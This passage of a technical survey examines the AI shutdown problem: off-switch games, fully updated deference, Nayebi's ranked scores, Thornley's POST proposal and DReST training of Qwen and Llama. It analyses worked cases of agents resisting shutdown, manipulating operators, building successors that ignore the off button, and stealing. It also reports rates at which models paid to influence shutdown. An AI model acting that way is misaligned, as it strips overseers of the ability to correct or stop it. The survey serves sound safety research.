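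The result depends on the human's choice being evidence about U_a. If lightning switched the robot off at random, and left it on with probability p, waiting would be worth p · E[U_a], which is never more than the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference that Soares and colleagues obtained, whereas the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

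### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original game. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 · 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

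Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. She might be mistaken about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. Some good bookings are then lost and some bad ones go through:

0.6 · (1 − ε) · 30 − 0.4 · ε · 20 = 18 − 26ε

Rob still asks unless Alice is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. But suppose Rob is nearly certain that she will like the hotel, and puts its value between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, where ε is the probability that Alice is wrong.

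| Rob's belief about the booking | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Ask, if Alice errs 2% of the time | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.5 | 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.7 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 39.2 | 0% |

The last row illustrates a corollary in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot that is certain of U_a gains nothing by deferring, and it has a reason not to defer if the human might make a mistake. The nearly certain Rob would also stop asking if asking Alice took time worth more than 0.5, even if she never made mistakes.

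Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the comparison to any belief and any pattern of human error. In their model, deferring beats acting if

P(plan is bad) · P(human stops it, if bad) · average loss > P(plan is good) · P(human stops it, if good) · average gain

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit the human blocks by mistake. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) replaced the assumed beliefs with those of a machine learning model trained on a person's stated preferences. They found that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

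Refusing to defer is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot with a mistaken belief reasons the same way about adults.

An agent can also be willing to listen without deferring. If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time and tells the nearly certain Rob not to book, Rob still expects the booking to be worth about 2.8, so it would hear her answer and then book anyway. Neth adds that some agents would not even want to listen. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts whether it will update its beliefs correctly.

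### Why designers cannot just add uncertainty

Designers might respond by making the robot more uncertain. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's approval rises with the plan's value, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human is sensible, a larger variance tends to strengthen the case for deferring.

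A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct statistical inference from its evidence. Extra uncertainty eventually reduced that value, and reduced it more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. Making the robot artificially uncertain would also violate the accurate-belief condition, which is the one this approach is best placed to meet.

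### When the prior is wrong

The approach was attractive because nobody had to write down the correct objective. Neth points out that if people can make mistakes, whether Rob defers depends on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey shows how much damage one programming error can do. A robot can choose a safe option worth 1 to the human, or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot thinks that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky option whatever θ is, so learning about θ can't change its choice. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in the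 other cases, so the overall expected value is negative whatever the human does.

Adding a stop instruction does not help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. If the designers hard-wire obedience to the instruction, the human can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route where the instruction is unavailable, the faulty version takes it. Carey notes that an error in the prior could do the same damage as the sign error.

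Carey also tests a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues. Their robot obeys every order for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted those orders, and keeps deferring if the predictions were poor. Suppose the robot classes a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, passes its own check, and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, it ignores shutdown orders from then on.

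Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not rely on the prior and the reward function being free of critical errors, because the button is for cases where everything else has failed. A small, verified module should be able to override the rest of the system, and the system should have some incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a design could be described as an assistance game, so Carey is criticizing only the reliance on uncertainty alone.

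Even without a programming error, a lopsided prior can make a robot impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a human and a robot finishing a small structure with one block each. The human wants either two blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. A "literal" robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. A person working alone who wants two side blocks must start at the side, while one who wants one of each could start with either. Seeing the human place a side block therefore doubles the robot's odds for the two-sided goal. If the robot began with a probability of 0.2 for that goal, it ends with one third and puts its block on top. Starting on top would not help the human, because it would rule out the two-sided structure. Whenever the prior is below one third, the human has no way to get that structure.

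Their solution is a "pragmatic" robot, which assumes that the human chooses actions partly to inform it. Somebody who wanted one of each would start on top, because that would make the goal clear, so the robot infers the other goal from a side block. In the limit of a fully rational human, this robot becomes certain of the right goal from any prior that doesn't rule that goal out. The proof covers games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward. This addresses the problem of lopsided priors, but it doesn't help with Carey's robot, which would choose the risky option even if it knew θ.

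A deeper worry is that people have no single utility function, so no prior is right. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be measured against each other. A robot that is uncertain which utility function a person has still assumes that the person has one.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They vary what each side can see, whereas Carey and Everitt compare algorithms. In their main example, an AI assistant has a program for deleting files. Only the human knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which type of program it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the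 program is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So in the best arrangement, the assistant acts half the time without consulting the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

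Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal for the assistant if its observations add nothing to the human's, and that never deferring is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's. Between these cases, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of program without asking. Because it asks only about the other type, the human can infer which type it has and refuse in the one case worth −5.

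An obvious remedy is for the assistant to report what it sees. In the first example, this raises the average to 2 and makes always asking optimal. The remedy works if the assistant can communicate everything relevant. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. A highly capable agent will probably know much more than it can explain to its operators, so limited communication matters most for the systems that people most want to be able to stop.

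Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human to avoid shutdown can be worrying even though it raises the human's own payoff here, because the payoff function may leave out part of what people care about.

### What happens once the agent has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them and decide for itself. Suppose that the first Rob could learn from Alice's travel records exactly what she wants, and that she errs 5 per cent of the time. Asking her is worth 16.7, while reading the records and acting on them is worth 18.

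Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as their main reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. Suppose an agent thinks one of three utility functions is the right one, and each is equally likely. It can score 10 on any one of them, but then scores 0 on the other two. People left to themselves would score 6 on the right one.

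| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick a function and maximise it | 3.3 |
| Accept shutdown and leave the matter to people | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people at a loss of 1, then maximise the right function | 9 |

If the agent had only the first two policies, it would accept shutdown. The third policy gives it a reason to resist while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn the answer later.

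Making the right function impossible to learn doesn't solve this. An agent that can learn nothing about it from people's behaviour also learns nothing when they press the switch. If no observation can reduce its uncertainty, the agent maximises the average of the possible functions, which amounts to a fixed objective.

Defenders of assistance games reply that nothing has gone wrong in this example. If the prior includes the right function and the agent learns correctly, people end up with 9 instead of 6, and shutting the agent down would have been a mistake by their own standards. These defenders see a wrong prior as the real problem, and think it is unreasonable to want an agent that learns from people but never finishes learning. Some add that full knowledge may take a long time to reach, and that models of human decisions could improve as fast as AI does in the meantime.

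The first reply is correct about the example, but it gives up the main reason for having a switch, which is that the prior may be wrong. An agent whose prior leaves out the right function will settle on a wrong one and then resist correction, just as an agent with a fixed objective does. It also has a reason to resist attempts to replace the prior itself.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) examines the incentives of an agent that regards its objective as settled and does not expect oversight to correct its mistakes. Such an agent sees oversight only as an ongoing risk of interruption. Caring about human welfare would stop it from wiping people out, but not necessarily from taking control of the few who hold the switch, since their welfare is a small part of the total. Clark's argument also suggests that an agent's doubt about its own competence could prolong its deference. Even if it is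 sure what people want, it has a reason to keep people who can catch its errors as long as that doubt remains.

### How long the agent stays correctable

This approach comes closest to meeting the accurate-belief condition. The agent uses its real probabilities for the switch and has no compensation term or altered planning world to exploit. It would not build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because pressing the button would not make tails any less bad for people. However, its beliefs about what people want are only as reasonable as its prior.

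An agent that is uncertain about its own objective meets the no-incentive condition only in special cases. In the off-switch game, a robot facing a rational and fully informed human has no reason to prevent a press or to switch itself off. But the robot isn't indifferent to the switch, because it values a press for the information it carries and has a reason to prevent a press it expects to be mistaken. Neth mentions a further risk, that an agent might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

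The building site example shows how long the updatability condition holds. Suppose the work is worth 10 to the operators if all goes well. With probability h it would do harm worth −20, which the operators would notice in time to press the button. Leaving the stop command out of the machinery saves 0.1. If the operators never press by mistake, the agent keeps the command as long as h is above 0.5 per cent (20 · h > 0.1). If they also press by mistake in 1 per cent of the cases where all is well, h must be above about 1 per cent.

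While h is high, the agent has its own reason to build successors that obey, without a list of forbidden successors or a scale for U_S. Later corrections need no extra mechanism either, because each one is more evidence about the same objective. Unlike Nayebi's strict ranking, however, this approach depends on the agent's uncertainty. As the agent learns what the operators want and becomes surer of its own plans, h falls, and below the threshold the agent leaves out the stop command. The operators lose very little if h really is that low, but they lose the switch when they most need it if the agent is confident only because its prior was wrong.

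## Strict priorities and incomplete preferences

An agent that keeps its stop command only while it doubts its own plans may drop the command once it becomes confident. A strict priority remains even when the agent is confident. The agent ranks plans first by how well they respect the switch, and considers the task only to break ties. Decision theorists call this ordering lexicographic because words in a dictionary are sorted the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match.

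### Why a fixed bonus for obedience is not enough

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a simple argument for a strict priority. In its model, a human has told a robot either to shut down (a* = 1) or to carry on (a* = 0). The robot then chooses a pair [a, x], where a is 1 if it shuts down and 0 if it doesn't, and x is the way it does its task. The robot should never block a shutdown the human wants or cause one the human doesn't want. Its ranking of tasks should also be independent of its ranking of shutdown and carrying on.

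Independence makes the robot's utility a sum of two parts, one for shutdown and one for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this sum can meet the other two requirements only if the shutdown part depends on the instruction. For example, the robot could receive a bonus G for following it:

utility = ν(x) + G if a = a*

utility = ν(x) if a ≠ a*

The obedience bonus G must exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If a building is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one building, but over 100 buildings the robot could gain up to 1,000. Since the number of tasks has no limit, no fixed bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus fails too, because ∞ + 3 equals ∞ + 7, and good and bad work would then score the same. Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep obedience and task value separate and compare obedience first.

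The argument works only if the robot's future is worth an unlimited amount. If each building counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and a bonus of 101 is enough. A strict priority mainly saves designers from working out this limit.

Benavoli and colleagues also explain why a robot may not learn the right priority from examples. If the training data leave out the human's instruction, the robot learns to prefer whichever people chose more often, shutting down or carrying on, and then causes or blocks shutdowns accordingly. They recommend building in the shutdown layer by hand and letting the robot learn only the task.

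### What a strict agent would give up

The instruction has already arrived when the robot in this model makes its choice, so the model does not cover attempts to influence the instruction. The building site does. Suppose that even carefully written software ignores 1 stop command in 100. The four plans then compare as follows, with the plain combination of U_N and U_S as the lower layer:

| Plan | Probability that somebody presses and the machinery ignores it | Probability that a press would work | Lower layer |
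|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 0.003 | 0.99 | 8.5 |
| Discourage pressing | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 8.8 |
| Provoke pressing | 0.009 | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 0.3 | 0 | 7.1 |

If the top layer minimises the probability of disobeying a press, the agent discourages pressing, however much this harms the task, because it can't disobey a press that never happens. The top layer should therefore measure whether a press would work. The agent then rejects the successor however much it would help with the task, which no compensation term could achieve, and the other three plans tie.

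The lower layer breaks the tie, still in favour of discouraging a press. If designers replaced that layer with the compensated values of 10, 9 and 9, the agent would choose plain work. With this combination, the agent would no longer neglect successors, as it does with the compensation term alone, but it would still manage the news.

A strict priority also brings back the problem of endless inspections, because the agent would give up all 10 units of U_N to raise the probability that a press works from 0.99 to 0.990001. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a strict rule against killing, which would forbid driving because every trip carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the command is clear and designers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot stops. However, it remains uncertain whether the machinery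 will carry out even a clear command.

Designers could treat every reliability above 0.99 as equally good. The agent would then get on with the building, but it would also let a more reliable switch deteriorate to 0.99 for the smallest saving. Holtman's penalty threshold has the same weakness.

### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi combines five scores:

- U_1, deference, is 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off.
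- U_2, switch access, is a penalty for any difference the agent makes to the probability that the off switch works.
- U_3, truthfulness, is 1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U_4, low impact, is a penalty for the average difference the agent makes to a range of other measures.
- U_5 is the value of the task, between −B and B.

The two penalties compare the agent's action with doing nothing at that step. The agent maximises a weighted sum:

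U = α_1 · U_1 + α_2 · U_2 + α_3 · U_3 + α_4 · U_4 + α_5 · U_5

The weights decrease from α_1 to α_5, with large enough gaps to imitate a strict ranking:

α_1 > α_3 + α_4/2 + B · α_5

α_3 > α_4/2 + B · α_5

α_4 > 2B · α_5 / c

Here c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. The last condition ensures that even this penalty outweighs the largest possible difference in the task. For example, with B = 10 and c = 0.01, the weights 6,000, 5,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

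Nayebi's Theorem 1 concerns a single round of the off-switch game, in which the human and the agent may know different things. The agent's best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch's reliability unaffected, tell the truth, avoid side effects and, within those limits, do its task as well as it can. Because U_1 rewards waiting for its own sake, the agent defers even when Garber and colleagues found that it would do better to act alone, and it would defer however poor the human's judgment was.

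Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. To prove that this design is beneficial, Nayebi assumes that people stop every plan they should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

### Imperfect learning and unprovable safety

A real system would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi's Theorem 2 limits the probability that an imperfect agent acts without approval, lies or has a forbidden side effect:

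P(failure) ≤ C · (ε_plan + 4 · ε_model)

The agent's planning falls short of the best policy by at most ε_plan, and its learned utility is wrong by at most ε_model. C depends on the margin by which the weights satisfy their three conditions, and is about 0.10 for the weights above.

The large weights make this bound hard to use. An error of only 0.001 in the learned deference score changes the total utility by 6, which alone raises the bound to 0.10 · 24 = 2.4. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a bound of 2.4 rules out nothing. Multiplying all four safety weights by the same factor barely helps, because the errors in total utility grow with the weights.

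Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds, under a condition that can hold only if the agent is short-sighted. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + α_4 + B · α_5, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. One of these margins is always smaller than α_4, and therefore smaller than a quarter of the sum, so γ must be below 1/9. The agent then values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one, which makes it of little use for long projects.

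Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. No program can solve it in general. For example, an agent could behave perfectly while running some program in the background, and disable its switch if that program finishes. A program that could always predict whether such an agent will disable its switch could also solve the halting problem.

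This result concerns arbitrary agents, such as one whose five scores an attacker has overwritten. Designers can still prove that a particular agent is safe. An auditor can also efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, and Nayebi shows that this can be done without revealing private data. But such a check cannot rule out a successor that misbehaves later.

### Penalties that outweigh the incentive

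Nayebi's agent uses its real beliefs about the switch, so it meets the accurate-belief condition. It meets the no-incentive condition only for actions that the penalties cover. The task score still simply combines the outcomes with and without a shutdown, so on the building site the agent scores 8.8 for discouraging a press, against 8.5 otherwise. The truthfulness score prevents the agent from lying to its operators, and Nayebi expects the impact penalty to block true statements that lead people towards irreversible outcomes. But selecting true, reassuring facts might change nothing that the penalty measures, and the agent would then choose by task score. The incentive to influence operators therefore remains, so Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies.

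On updatability, the penalties treat gains and losses in switch access alike. The agent won't sacrifice anything to make the switch more reliable, so it doesn't test the switch endlessly, as an agent with strictly ranked objectives would. But if rain is about to ruin the button's cable, the switch will fail if the agent does nothing, so repairing it counts as a gain in access and is penalised.

Nayebi suggests treating changes of objective similarly, by including in U_4 a measure of whether the five scores and their weights remain the same. The agent then loses utility if it changes them or persuades people to change them. It also loses utility if it blocks an edit that people are already making, because the edit would have gone through if the agent had done nothing. It therefore neither resists the edit nor helps with it.

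Nayebi handles successors by defining the action that creates a new agent so that the new agent inherits the same scores. This assumes a property that researchers try to prove for other designs. The definition also does not obviously cover ordinary machine software that omits the stop command.

### Preferences only between equally long lives

A strict ranking still compares every pair of plans, a property economists call completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops this property because the theorems that predict trouble with shutdown assume it.

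Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent can prefer a productive week to an idle one, but it has no preference between a week-long trajectory and a month-long one.

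A POST-agent's lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths is not the same as indifference. If an agent is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, adding a single paperclip to the long one makes the agent prefer it. A POST-agent still chooses between them at random, however much either improves. No single utility scale can represent this, because the long trajectory would need the same utility as both the original short trajectory and an improved version of it, which the agent prefers to the original.

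One objection is that the agent would also choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that real choices are between gambles. Whatever a competent agent does, it gives every possible shutdown time some probability, because it could never revise a probability of zero. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore gambles over the same set of shutdown times, and the agent can prefer one of them.

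To work out which the agent prefers, Thornley also assumes that an agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, someone who likes all the ice creams on a prize wheel equally will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Together with POST, this implies Neutrality, the condition that the agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more.

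Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Probability of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist. A neutral agent compares the choices at each length and allows the shutdown, because resisting always leaves it one paperclip worse off. Even if its goals are badly wrong, a neutral agent has no reason to resist whenever resistance uses resources it could have spent on those goals. Thornley argues that this is nearly always the case.

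### From Neutrality to a full decision rule

Neutrality gives no answer if one plan is better at one length and another plan at a different length, as with most investments. Under a few further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent chooses the plan with the highest sum

Σ_l E[u_l | shutdown at time l; plan]

where u_l is its utility function for trajectories of length l. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. To make the utilities comparable, designers train the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of gambles. An agent that follows this rule, which Thornley calls Neutrality+, can still make long-term investments. It acts as you might if you were certain that you could not affect your chance of dying at any moment.

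The rule resembles the fixed weights that led an agent to tie its shutdown button to an asteroid strike, with one term for each time of shutdown. On the building site, suppose an early press leaves each plan with a tenth of its usual U_N:

| Plan | U_N after an early press | U_N without a press | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Discourage pressing | 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Provoke pressing | 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 |
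| Build a successor that ignores the button | 1.01 | 10.1 | 11.11 |

The agent prefers plain work to both kinds of manipulation, and the designers did not have to choose a payoff for shutdown. But the successor plan is slightly better at both lengths, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it.

Thornley replies that the agent could most easily make new agents by copying itself, and that the copies would be neutral too. Removing a copy's neutrality while keeping its abilities would probably require training, which people could watch for. In the online discussion of later experiments, a defender of the proposal conceded that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents, but added that the agent would not give anything up to create them secretly. These replies are somewhat persuasive for a successor as capable as the agent. They do not cover crane control software, which is not a copy of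 the agent and is easier to write without a stop command.

The agent may also block its switch by accident. Thornley imagines the agent building a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, and recommends giving people several ways to shut the agent down. This makes such an accident less likely without giving the agent any reason to keep the switches working.

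### Training with DReST

Most training methods reward the agent for finding the single best action, so designers need a different reward to teach it to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, without being able to see or remember how long its earlier games lasted. In game i, it receives the following reward for collecting a coin worth c:

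λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long game four times in a row. In the fifth game, c/m is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81 if the agent chooses the long game again and by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it chooses the short one. The agent does best by varying the length, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary the length at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policies under this reward choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at each length.

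Their experiments used simple learners in a single gridworld. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. The researchers trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They scored neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible episode lengths, with a maximum score of 1 for two lengths. They scored usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected at the length it chose.

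The networks scored about 0.75 on both measures. On the new grids, they were more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with one training algorithm and 18 per cent with the other. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices may have prevented the networks from memorising the training grids.

The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaces the original language-model experiment with a larger one. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. The first test used 500 similar prompts about new kinds of task. The second used 500 prompts of a kind the models had not trained on, in which they could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every trajectory length. This trade always raised the average score, but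 a neutral agent would never make it because it lowered the score at every length.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

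The second test matters more because the models had learned only to choose at random between lengths, and this also made them less willing to give something up for a later shutdown. A move towards random choice alone would not explain the change, because it would have brought the probabilities closer to 0.5. But a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still give something up in 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

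On control prompts, Qwen still influenced shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, as Neutrality requires. Llama became less likely to do so, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. In an earlier experiment, training reduced the rate at which a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent.

### The price of ignoring the odds

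Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. The usefulness score does not measure this loss, because it compares an agent only with what was possible at the game length it chose. In one example grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game or one worth 4 in a long game. A perfectly neutral and useful agent averages 3, while an ordinary agent always collects 4. Thornley expects the loss to disappear for an agent that follows Neutrality+ in the real world, where every choice is a gamble over the same lengths. The experiments have not yet tested this.

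Even there, the agent can be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent manages a user's bank balance and can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. Theft makes an early shutdown 99 per cent likely, while honest work makes it 1 per cent likely. If the agent avoids an early shutdown, it earns another 100 dollars. Honest work therefore yields 100 dollars on average and theft only 3, but theft yields 1 dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals.

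Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down, retrain it to dislike theft, and do the same for every other fault they find. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, but it helps less when the first reckless act does lasting damage.

Hudson's objection to designs that rely on very unlikely events also applies to Neutrality+, which counts every possible time of shutdown, however improbable. Suppose the operators have announced that they will almost certainly shut the site down tonight. The agent can finish a wall worth 5 today, or start on foundations that will be worth 20 next month if it is still running. If being shut down tonight and still running next month count equally, the wall scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the foundations score 0 + 20 = 20, so the agent starts on the foundations. To plan them, it has to imagine what might have stopped the operators from shutting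 it down.

Thornley responds to a similar worry by arguing that designers can scale the utility functions so that the agent acts on whatever probabilities of shutdown they choose. But the scales are fixed during training, so the agent can't adjust them when the operators make an announcement.

Conditioning on the time of shutdown also lets the agent treat survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose that surviving after resisting would show the paperclip agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. With equal scales, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only feeble attempts. This answer holds if feeble attempts usually fail, but not if the agent finds a low-effort method that works.

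### Managing the news again

The agent can also manage the news. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent earns 2 dollars over two steps and learns the result of a coin toss. After bad news, it earns nothing in the third step. After good news, it would earn 3 dollars in the third step, but there is a 0.8 probability that people will shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist the agent's shutdown if the news is good, which lowers this probability to 0.2.

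If the agent survives until the third step, it expects to earn 2.5 dollars in total without the robot and 3.33 with it, because with the robot, survival is evidence of good news. With equal scales, it would give up about 0.4 dollars at each length to build the robot.

Thornley points out that the agent must commit itself before it learns how the coin landed. Afterwards, a neutral agent has no reason to resist, whatever the result. Commitments also use resources, and people can make them require more. These points limit the problem, but a capable agent can still make commitments such as building a robot.

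POST therefore meets the basic form of the no-incentive condition but fails the strong form. Thornley stresses that the agent needs no false beliefs, because it can know exactly how its actions affect the time of shutdown without caring when shutdown happens. That makes the agent easier to train reliably than one that wrongly thinks shutdown is impossible. But the accurate-belief condition concerns the probabilities an agent acts on, and the agent that steals ignores probabilities it knows.

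### Whether the preferences last

Critics have long argued that agents with incomplete preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look acceptable, and that these agents might therefore fill in the gaps in their preferences. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need to be able to train an agent to do it.

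A neutral agent has another reason to change itself. It can prefer gamble X to gamble Y, yet prefer Y to X when a coin toss might replace either gamble with some third outcome. Before the toss, it could therefore gain by changing the preferences it will have afterwards. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and to require a lot of resources. He also expects them to be easy to notice, because a neutral agent won't use resources to hide them. This last point depends on the method that uses the fewest resources also being visible.

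Training may also fail to instil POST. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that instilling POST might be as hard as giving an agent the right goals, in which case it would be a poor safeguard against wrong goals. POST's defenders expect it to be easier, because the condition is simple and trainers can observe the length of a trajectory directly. The planned comparison with other conditions will test this expectation better than the present results do. Later training could also undo POST, since an ordinary reward favours whichever length earns more. Before DReST training, Qwen almost always chose the longer trajectory.

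POST also covers only one kind of update. If people change the agent's objective without shutting it down, its trajectory may be just as long as it would have been otherwise, so POST allows the agent to prefer the trajectory in which its objective stays the same. Operators can avoid this problem by shutting the agent down, retraining it and restarting it. Designers could also try to remove the agent's preferences between trajectories with different updates. Thornley mentions that the same approach could work for any situations between which an agent should have no preferences.

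### Two subagents with a veto each

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) propose an agent made of two subagents, each of which can veto the agent's actions. One pursues U_N as if an outside intervention held the button up, and the other pursues U_S as if an intervention pushed it down. The agent's preferences are incomplete because it prefers neither of two plans when each subagent favours a different one.

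Unlike causal indifference, this design needs no weights, so the scale of U_S does not matter. On the building site, the first subagent values plain work at 10, discouraging or provoking a press at 9 each, and the successor that ignores the button at 10.1. The second subagent values the successor at 0 and the other three plans at 5 each. If plain work is the fallback, the first subagent vetoes discouraging or provoking a press and the second vetoes the successor, so the agent works plainly.

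The result depends on the fallback. If the agent has already started on the successor, the first subagent vetoes a return to plain work, which would reduce its value by 0.1. If the fallback is to do nothing, and the machinery ignores 1 stop command in 100, plain work reduces the second subagent's value from 5 to 4.95, so that subagent vetoes it and nothing gets built. A veto can therefore be as rigid as a strict priority, unless the subagents can make bargains that leave both better off. Thornley raises a related problem for theories in which agents without a preference stick to the status quo: some choices have no obvious status quo.

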